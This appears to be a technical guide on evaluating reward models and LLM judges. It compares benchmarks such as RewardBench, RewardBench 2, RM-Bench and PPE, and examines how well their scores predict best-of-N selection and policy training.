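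The total is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in the instruction-following domain counts three times as much as one in Focus. The highest total in Liu and colleagues' paper is 86.5, for the experimental 8-billion-parameter model that also holds the RewardBench record. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.0 for a judge that looks up rubrics and runs checks before it decides, and 86.0 when the judge also receives material specific to each prompt, such as a list of constraints. The underlying model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores 81.1 without the rubrics, checks or prompt-specific material.

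Reward models already score close to the ceiling on Focus and Safety. Perfect scores in both domains would raise the total of the model that scored 86.5 overall by only 0.6 points. Instruction following accounts for about 40% of the points it still loses. LLM judges have more room to improve on Focus, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5, although it scored 89.8 on Math.

Safety can still show damage, as in *VERA* (2026), where adapting an 8-billion-parameter judge cut its accuracy there from 81.4% to 50.4%.

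### Why RewardBench 2 scores are lower

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. It would be easy to take this as a failure to transfer to new prompts, but much of it comes from having four answers. If an evaluator beats each wrong answer 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it picks the correct answer with probability

$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

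so an accuracy of 90% on pairs becomes 73%. Real comparisons are not independent, because all three involve the same correct answer. An evaluator that underrates this answer is likely to lose several comparisons at once, and those losses cost it only one prompt.

Nandakishore scored the same judges on RewardBench 2 in both formats, leaving out Ties. "Predicted" is the pairwise accuracy cubed.

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2, pairs | Four answers, predicted | Four answers, actual |
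|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 97.6 | 95.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8 | 82.7 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 75.8 | 43.6 | 67.5 |

The prediction is close for the reward model and far too low for the two LLM judges. The Qwen models also receive all four answers in one prompt, which is a different task from comparing pairs.

The table also separates the two causes of the lower scores. Qwen3-8B lost 2.0 points when the material changed from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 and another 8.3 when it had to choose among four answers. The four-answer format accounts for 70% to 81% of the drop for all three judges. A team whose evaluator scores 90 on RewardBench and 75 on RewardBench 2 therefore shouldn't conclude that it has a transfer problem. The gain on each benchmark from tuning is more informative than the gap between the two scores.

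Published totals are also calculated differently. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each prompt into three pairs, which raises scores. *VERA* averages over four orderings of the answers and has its judges pick an answer in Ties, so its Ties results aren't comparable with published ones that depend on score margins. *RewardBench 2* tests LLM judges in two ways, by having them choose among four answers and by having them rate each answer separately, and reports the better result. A team should use the same method for its tuned and untuned judges. A Stanford page on *RewardBench 2* provides 188 evaluators' responses to individual prompts, which allows paired comparisons with many of those evaluators.

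### Style and wording

Each of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Style favours the correct answer in the three Easy comparisons, is the same for both answers in the three Normal ones, and favours the incorrect answer in the three Hard ones.

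| Reward model | RewardBench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

ArmoRM and the Skywork Gemma model score almost the same in the Normal condition, where style favours neither answer. The Gemma model scores four points higher on RewardBench, but its accuracy falls below 50% in the Hard condition, where the wrong answer has better formatting. The Normal score measures how well an evaluator judges content, and the gap between the Easy and Hard scores measures how much style sways it. The overall score mixes the two, so it is best to report all three conditions.

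The 2024 Skywork models have plenty of room to improve here, but strong current judges don't. Qwen3.5-27B scores 89.8 overall without tuning.

reWordBench, by Wu and colleagues, changes the wording of RewardBench's inputs, for example by adding typos. The labels stay the same, so a drop between the original and the rewritten version is hard to blame on more difficult questions. This makes it a good companion to a RewardBench score that seems too high. An evaluator that learnt the benchmark's particular phrasing should lose more than one that didn't. The test says nothing about new subjects or new kinds of answers.

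### Human votes, checkable answers and everyday tasks

The Preference part of PPE has about 10,200 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users voted on. The answers come from 20 models, and the conversations cover more than 121 languages. The votes reflect what users liked, which may be very different from a team's own labelling rules. Users also disagree with each other, which limits how high any evaluator can score. *J1* lists scores of 65.9 for Llama-3.3-70B and only 68.0 for DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model.

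PPE Correctness separates those two models better, with scores of 65.7 and 76.5. Its 12,700 pairs contain answers by four models to questions from well-known public benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. The labels record which answer is correct, so differences in taste don't affect them. However, because these benchmarks are public, a base model may have seen the questions in training.

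RMB has 25,845 test cases across 49 practical applications, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). It tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately, using both pairs and longer lists of answers. On the lists, GPT-4o scores 66.1 and the Skywork Gemma model scores 61.5, although the Skywork model scores higher on RewardBench. RMB is a sensible choice for testing an evaluator that has to handle many kinds of requests. However, its labels come from people or language models, so a low score may partly reflect a difference between their standards and the evaluator's.

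Averages over these benchmarks can mislead because one benchmark can account for much of a gain. Wang, He and colleagues replaced the scoring layer of a reward model with a diffusion model, which produces a spread of possible scores instead of one number. Their model averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which had the same training data. It scored 13.4 points higher than ArmoRM on RMB but 0.9 points lower on RewardBench 2. Without RMB, the gain in the average is about half as large.

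### Newer and more specialised tests

Several benchmarks of 2026 ask for a ranking of several answers instead of a single choice. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) does this for instruction following and measures agreement with the correct ranking by Kendall correlation. If no answers tie, a correlation of τ means that the evaluator puts (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs in the right order. Chen and colleagues list these results:

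| Evaluator | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM | 0.524 | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.411 | 71% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.048 | 52% |

The Skywork model scores higher than Qwen3.5-27B on RewardBench 2 (84.1 against 81.1), and its 66.2% on that benchmark's precise instruction following is among the best published results. Yet it does little better than guessing on the newer IF-RewardBench. RewardBench 2 tests instruction following with one checkable rule per prompt, while IF-RewardBench also covers long conversations and system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. IF-RewardBench also requires ranking several imperfect answers, which is harder than spotting the only one that follows a rule. A team that needs a judge of instruction following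 should probably trust IF-RewardBench more.

Other tests suit particular uses. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) ranks pieces of writing by how well they meet specific requirements. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists VerifyBench, for expert answers in science and mathematics, and LongJudgeBench, for long texts. *RM-OPD* includes Themis-CodeRewardBench for code. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether judges can tell from screenshots and action logs if an AI agent completed a task on a computer. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* covers text and images together. The best judges it tested scored 66% to 75% on its 4,000 pairs, while people scored more than 90%.

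Such tests, like *LegalRewardBench* for law, matter most when the evaluator will work in the same domain.

### A small suite for a given use

Three or four public benchmarks are usually enough if each covers a distribution shift the evaluator will face. Running every available benchmark takes a lot of compute and produces so many scores that some will improve by chance.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Guessing score |
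|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Damage to abilities the evaluator already had | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | New human prompts, with four answers | 25% |
| RM-Bench | Changes of style with the same content | 50% |
| reWordBench | Changes of wording | 50% |
| PPE Preference | The taste of chatbot users | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | Checkable answers from several models | 50% on pairs |
| RMB | A wide range of everyday tasks | 50% on pairs |
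| JudgeBench | Subtle errors by one strong model | 50%, or 25% if both orders count |

Suppose a team tunes a judge to compare replies to customers' billing questions, and expects to switch to a newer chatbot that writes longer answers. RM-Bench is an obvious choice, because the judge must not reward length for its own sake. The factuality and instruction-following domains of RewardBench 2 are also relevant, and RewardBench can be used to check whether tuning has made the judge worse at other tasks. JudgeBench's coding and mathematics problems would add little. Nathan Lambert gives similar advice in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, where he recommends choosing by the dimensions that matter for the application rather than by one overall score.

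The benchmarks should differ enough that a change can raise scores on one and lower them on another. Chen and colleagues added evaluation rules and prompt-specific material directly to Qwen3.5-27B's prompt. The judge gained 3.5 points on RewardBench 2 and 5.8 on JudgeBench but lost 14.9 on RM-Bench. Someone who had run only the first two benchmarks would have seen only gains and had reason to adopt the change.

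None of the public tests contains prompts from the team's own customers, so a private test set is the most valuable part of the suite. Its prompts should come from actual use, preferably collected after the training data was complete. Some answers should come from the newest model the team plans to use. Two people should label each pair independently, and their rate of agreement is a rough estimate of the highest score worth aiming for. It is also worth holding back part of the set until the evaluator is finished. If the judge runs on an outside provider's servers, the team should check that the provider won't train on the inputs.

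### When a public suite becomes a training target

Any benchmark that developers use to make decisions gradually stops being an independent test. In *Patterning in Practice*, for example, Wang and colleagues reweighted their training data to suit RM-Bench. Their version with finer targets did worse on RewardBench 2, but it would have looked like a clear improvement if they had reported only RM-Bench.

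*Beyond Rubrics* used 100 prompts from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to develop its evaluation instructions and tested on the rest. This split is a fair way to measure how well a judge adapts to the benchmark, but that is in-domain performance. The split also leaves only 60 test prompts for precise instruction following.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that a test becomes circular if judges from the same family supply the training reward and then grade the result. Even a private test set can have this problem if a model from the same family as the tuned judge wrote the labels.

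RewardBench 2's prompts are public, so later models may have trained on them. A team can at least avoid tuning to some benchmarks itself by deciding in advance which ones it will use during development and which it will run only once, at the end. It should report scores from the development benchmarks alongside the in-domain result. It should also replace some of the pairs in the private set every few months, keeping enough old ones to tell whether a change in the score comes from the evaluator or from the new pairs.

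## Checking whether a benchmark gain helps in use

Benchmark accuracy predicts fairly well how well an evaluator will pick the best of several sampled answers. It predicts much less reliably how well the evaluator will train a policy (the language model in training) or rank finished systems, although very low accuracy suggests that training will also go poorly.

### Picking the best of sixteen answers

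*RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models on prompts from seven existing tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from 16 that Tülu 3 8B SFT had generated for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality was the best predictor of that quality.

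The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. When they tried stronger models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the reward model's choice mattered less. A team with a strong policy should therefore expect a weaker correlation than 0.87.

The 113 reward models also had widely varying scores, which tends to raise a correlation. The paper lists RewardBench scores and best-of-16 results for 17 reward models, and the correlation calculated from those figures is 0.95. But the researchers made three of the 17 deliberately bad by training them on pairs with the labels swapped. Without those three, the correlation drops to 0.43, which is not clearly different from zero with only 14 models. For RewardBench 2 scores, the correlation across the same 14 models is higher, at 0.65.

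*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also found that, for publicly available reward models, RewardBench rankings predicted best-of-N results less well than rankings on its own benchmark did. A RewardBench score can separate a good evaluator from a terrible one, but a two-point difference between good evaluators is weak evidence about which will pick better answers.

### Training a policy

The second study in *RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In this reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Every run started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

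| Reward models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy | 76.2–85.9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on swapped labels | 21.9–67.9 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 87.1–88.3 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different model | 88.6–89.3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

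In the first row, the nine matched reward models span almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them score within 1.2 points of each other. Even that 1.2-point spread may be mostly noise, since two of the nine have identical listed training settings but led to policy scores of 59.5 and 60.3. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is −0.10 for these nine. Adding the five mismatched models makes it −0.81, because they have the highest RewardBench 2 scores and worse PPO results than any of the nine.

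The researchers isolated the effect of the starting model by training a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same data and settings as the two matched models just mentioned. It scored more than ten points higher on RewardBench (89.3 against 78.7 and 78.8), yet its policy reached only 56.4. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT descend from the same base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem.

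The three Llama-based reward models had the best best-of-16 results of all 17, so they were able to judge the starting policy's answers. The trouble probably begins when PPO changes the policy. Best-of-N draws every answer from a fixed policy, whereas PPO moves the policy towards whatever scores well, and its answers may become unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one kind of bad answer that the policy produces once in a thousand attempts. This error will rarely affect a choice among 16 answers, but training can make that kind of answer common.

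*RewardBench 2* also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on. A reward model built on a different model from the policy may therefore push the policy towards an unfamiliar style. The paper advises teams to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the checkpoint.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared four reward models, including two 13-billion-parameter models that were trained on different data and scored 61.0 and 79.8 on RewardBench. The higher-scoring model gained 1.5 points more in best-of-N, but the policy trained with it averaged 0.6 points lower. A RewardBench gain of two points, or no gain at all, is therefore very weak evidence of how well a policy will perform.

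### Human votes on nine trained policies

Both of those studies measured policies on standard tests. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people instead, as part of their work on the PPE benchmark. They took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to tune a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. The untuned model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
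2. The reward model scored them. The best answer became the chosen one, and another answer, picked at random by rank, became the rejected one.
3. The researchers tuned the model on these pairs with DPO.
4. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the tuned models blind, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

The best policy, tuned with Athene-RM-70B, got an Arena Score of 1216, against 1178 for the untuned model. On the usual scale for such scores, users would prefer it to the untuned model about 55% of the time. Five of the nine reward models produced policies whose 95% intervals overlap with the untuned model's, so these policies showed no clear improvement. Both 2024 Skywork models, which scored 92.5 and 93.8 on RewardBench, were among those five. Liu and colleagues had warned that such high scores might reflect overfitting, and the scores did not translate into a better training signal, at least in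 this experiment.

Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the human results. Accuracy on PPE's own human votes had a correlation of 0.77 with those results. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the categories where each reward model was weakest, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

Nine models are very few for such claims. A correlation has to be beyond about ±0.67 to be distinguishable from zero, and the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The interval also doesn't account for the researchers comparing many measures and highlighting the best. Removing a single model can also change a correlation substantially. Calculated from the published tables, the correlation between accuracy on PPE's checkable answers and Arena Score is 0.60, but it falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

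The negative RewardBench result is weak evidence that higher scores do harm, because Frick and colleagues chose reward models from near the top of the leaderboard, where differences are small. Policy drift can't explain the result, because the reward models scored only answers from the untuned model. A more likely reason is that RewardBench measures different qualities from those Chatbot Arena users prefer.

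### Ranking finished systems

An evaluator that makes many mistakes on single answers can still rank chatbots well, because its errors may cancel out over thousands of comparisons. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li et al.) reports that, on hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of individual human votes, the lowest accuracy in the table. Yet its ranking of 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from human votes, the highest of any reward model. InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with 62.1% of votes, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.76.

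A team that uses a judge to compare systems should therefore test whether the judge ranks a few systems in the same order as people already have. If the team relies on pairwise accuracy instead, it could choose the wrong judge.

### Equal accuracy, different spread

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread as the variance of the rewards for the policy's own answers:

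$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Here π is the policy, y is an answer it writes to prompt x, and r̄ is the average reward for its answers to x. In this invented example, two evaluators both rank five answers correctly, so both have 100% accuracy.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
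| Best | 25% | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| Good | 25% | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| Weak | 25% | −0.3 | 0.89 |
| Bad | 25% | −0.9 | 0.87 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Variance | | 0.45 | 0.0005 |

Both evaluators use nearly the same range of scores, but B uses most of it to separate sensible answers from gibberish, which this policy hardly ever writes. In a simple policy with one adjustable weight per answer, an update changes each weight in proportion to

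$$\pi(y \mid x)\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)$$

For the best answer, this is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 with A and 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 with B, so the push towards it is 30 times weaker with B. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. B's variance is 900 times lower, so its minimum time is almost ten times longer. In best-of-N, A and B would be equally good, because both would always pick the best answer.

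The spread also depends on the policy. B would give a strong signal for a very weak policy that often writes gibberish. This is one reason no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training reward models on different mixtures of answers. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. The table shows the two extremes.

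| | Trained on other models' answers | Trained on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other models' answers | 76.2% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Variance of rewards | 0.314 | 0.630 |

The first reward model would score 13 points higher on a benchmark made of other models' answers, although the second is better at judging the policy in question. Across the experiment, variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's real improvement after one pass through the training prompts, while accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51. These figures come from only a few training setups, including an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and very low variance, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

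High reward variance isn't enough by itself, because an evaluator that scores answers far apart but in the wrong order trains the policy towards the wrong answers faster. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it made the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the reward that stood in for human judgment.

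### Mistakes that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) add in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some wrong rankings matter more than others. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer 30% of the time, the best answer 1% of the time and bad answers otherwise. If their true rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1, the average is −0.44. By the update formula above, the push towards the mediocre answer is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, and the push towards the best answer is only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy may therefore settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. An evaluator that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 would remove the push towards it and could speed up learning.

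Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to ignore a wrong ranking if the rejected answers all score below the policy's average reward, since training will rarely favour such answers. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. They found similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

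### Comparing preference datasets

Preference data that produces a good reward model isn't necessarily good for tuning a policy, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). They had 30 language models answer each prompt and tried several ways of choosing which two answers to pair. They then used each dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to tune a policy with DPO. The table gives the gains in percentage points over the same starting model.

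| How the pairs were chosen | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| A large Qwen model's answer against a tiny one's | +10.0 | +13.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +33.9 | +12.0 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | +29.7 | +1.6 |
| At random | +27.8 | +4.6 |

The first method gave the best policy with DPO but by far the worst reward model, so a team that used RewardBench 2 to compare datasets for DPO would have rejected it. The policy advantage disappeared with two other tuning algorithms.

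### Accuracy as a filter

Accuracy still matters. In the PPO study, training with the reward model that scored 21.9 on RewardBench lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, and training with one that scored 54.2 left it practically unchanged. *RewardBench 2* concludes that good accuracy is necessary for successful training but doesn't guarantee it. Razin and colleagues also expect less accurate reward models to be more prone to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the policy's answers get worse.

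A benchmark can therefore be used to rule out very weak candidates before training. The cutoff should be lenient because it varies between setups. In the PPO study, a matched reward model with a RewardBench score of 76 did as well as one with 86, while in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* even a score of 61 was enough. Among evaluators that pass the cutoff, a difference of a few points is a poor reason to prefer one over another.

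### A best-of-N check on the team's own prompts

A team can test a tuned evaluator on its intended task without training a policy. The team collects prompts from real use, samples 16 answers to each from its current policy, and has the old and new evaluators each pick the best one. An LLM judge that only compares pairs can pick by knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons per prompt.

The team then grades the picks with a measure that neither evaluator influenced, such as unit tests, known answers or blind human ratings, and not with another judge from the same model family. Human graders only need to see the prompts where the two picks differ.

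For tasks with checkable answers, a useful summary is the share of the possible improvement that the evaluator achieves:

$$\text{Share} = \frac{A_{\text{picked}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A_picked is the accuracy of the evaluator's picks, A_random is the accuracy of random picks, and A_best is the share of prompts with at least one correct answer among the 16. Suppose random picks are right 50% of the time and 80% of prompts have a correct answer. If tuning raises the accuracy of the evaluator's picks from 62% to 65%, the share of the possible gain over random picking that it achieves, (A_picked − A_random) / (A_best − A_random), rises from 40% to 50%.

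Detecting such a gain takes a fairly large sample. With 300 prompts, the new evaluator might be right on 30 where the old one is wrong, and wrong on 21 where the old one is right. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 81/51 = 1.6, so the difference could easily be luck. With 800 prompts and the same proportions, the counts would be 80 and 56, giving a statistic of 4.2, which passes the 5% threshold.

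Two additions take almost no extra work. The first is a baseline that always picks the longest answer. On PPE's hard prompts, a baseline that favours length agreed with 59.8% of human votes, slightly more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, so beating a random pick is weak evidence that an evaluator is good. The second is to repeat the calculation with 2, 4 and 8 of the 16 answers. The quality of the chosen answer should rise as the evaluator gets more to choose from. If it starts to fall, the evaluator is picking rare bad answers that it scores too highly, as Frick and colleagues saw with many reward models on a coding test. A policy trained against that evaluator would probably learn to produce such answers too.

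An evaluator that fails this check shouldn't be used to train a policy, but passing isn't enough, since the Llama-based reward models in the PPO study would have passed easily. The team should also build the evaluator from the same model as the policy and check that its scores for the policy's answers are well spread out. It can then run a short training pilot with each of the old and new evaluators and grade both policies with the same independent measure.
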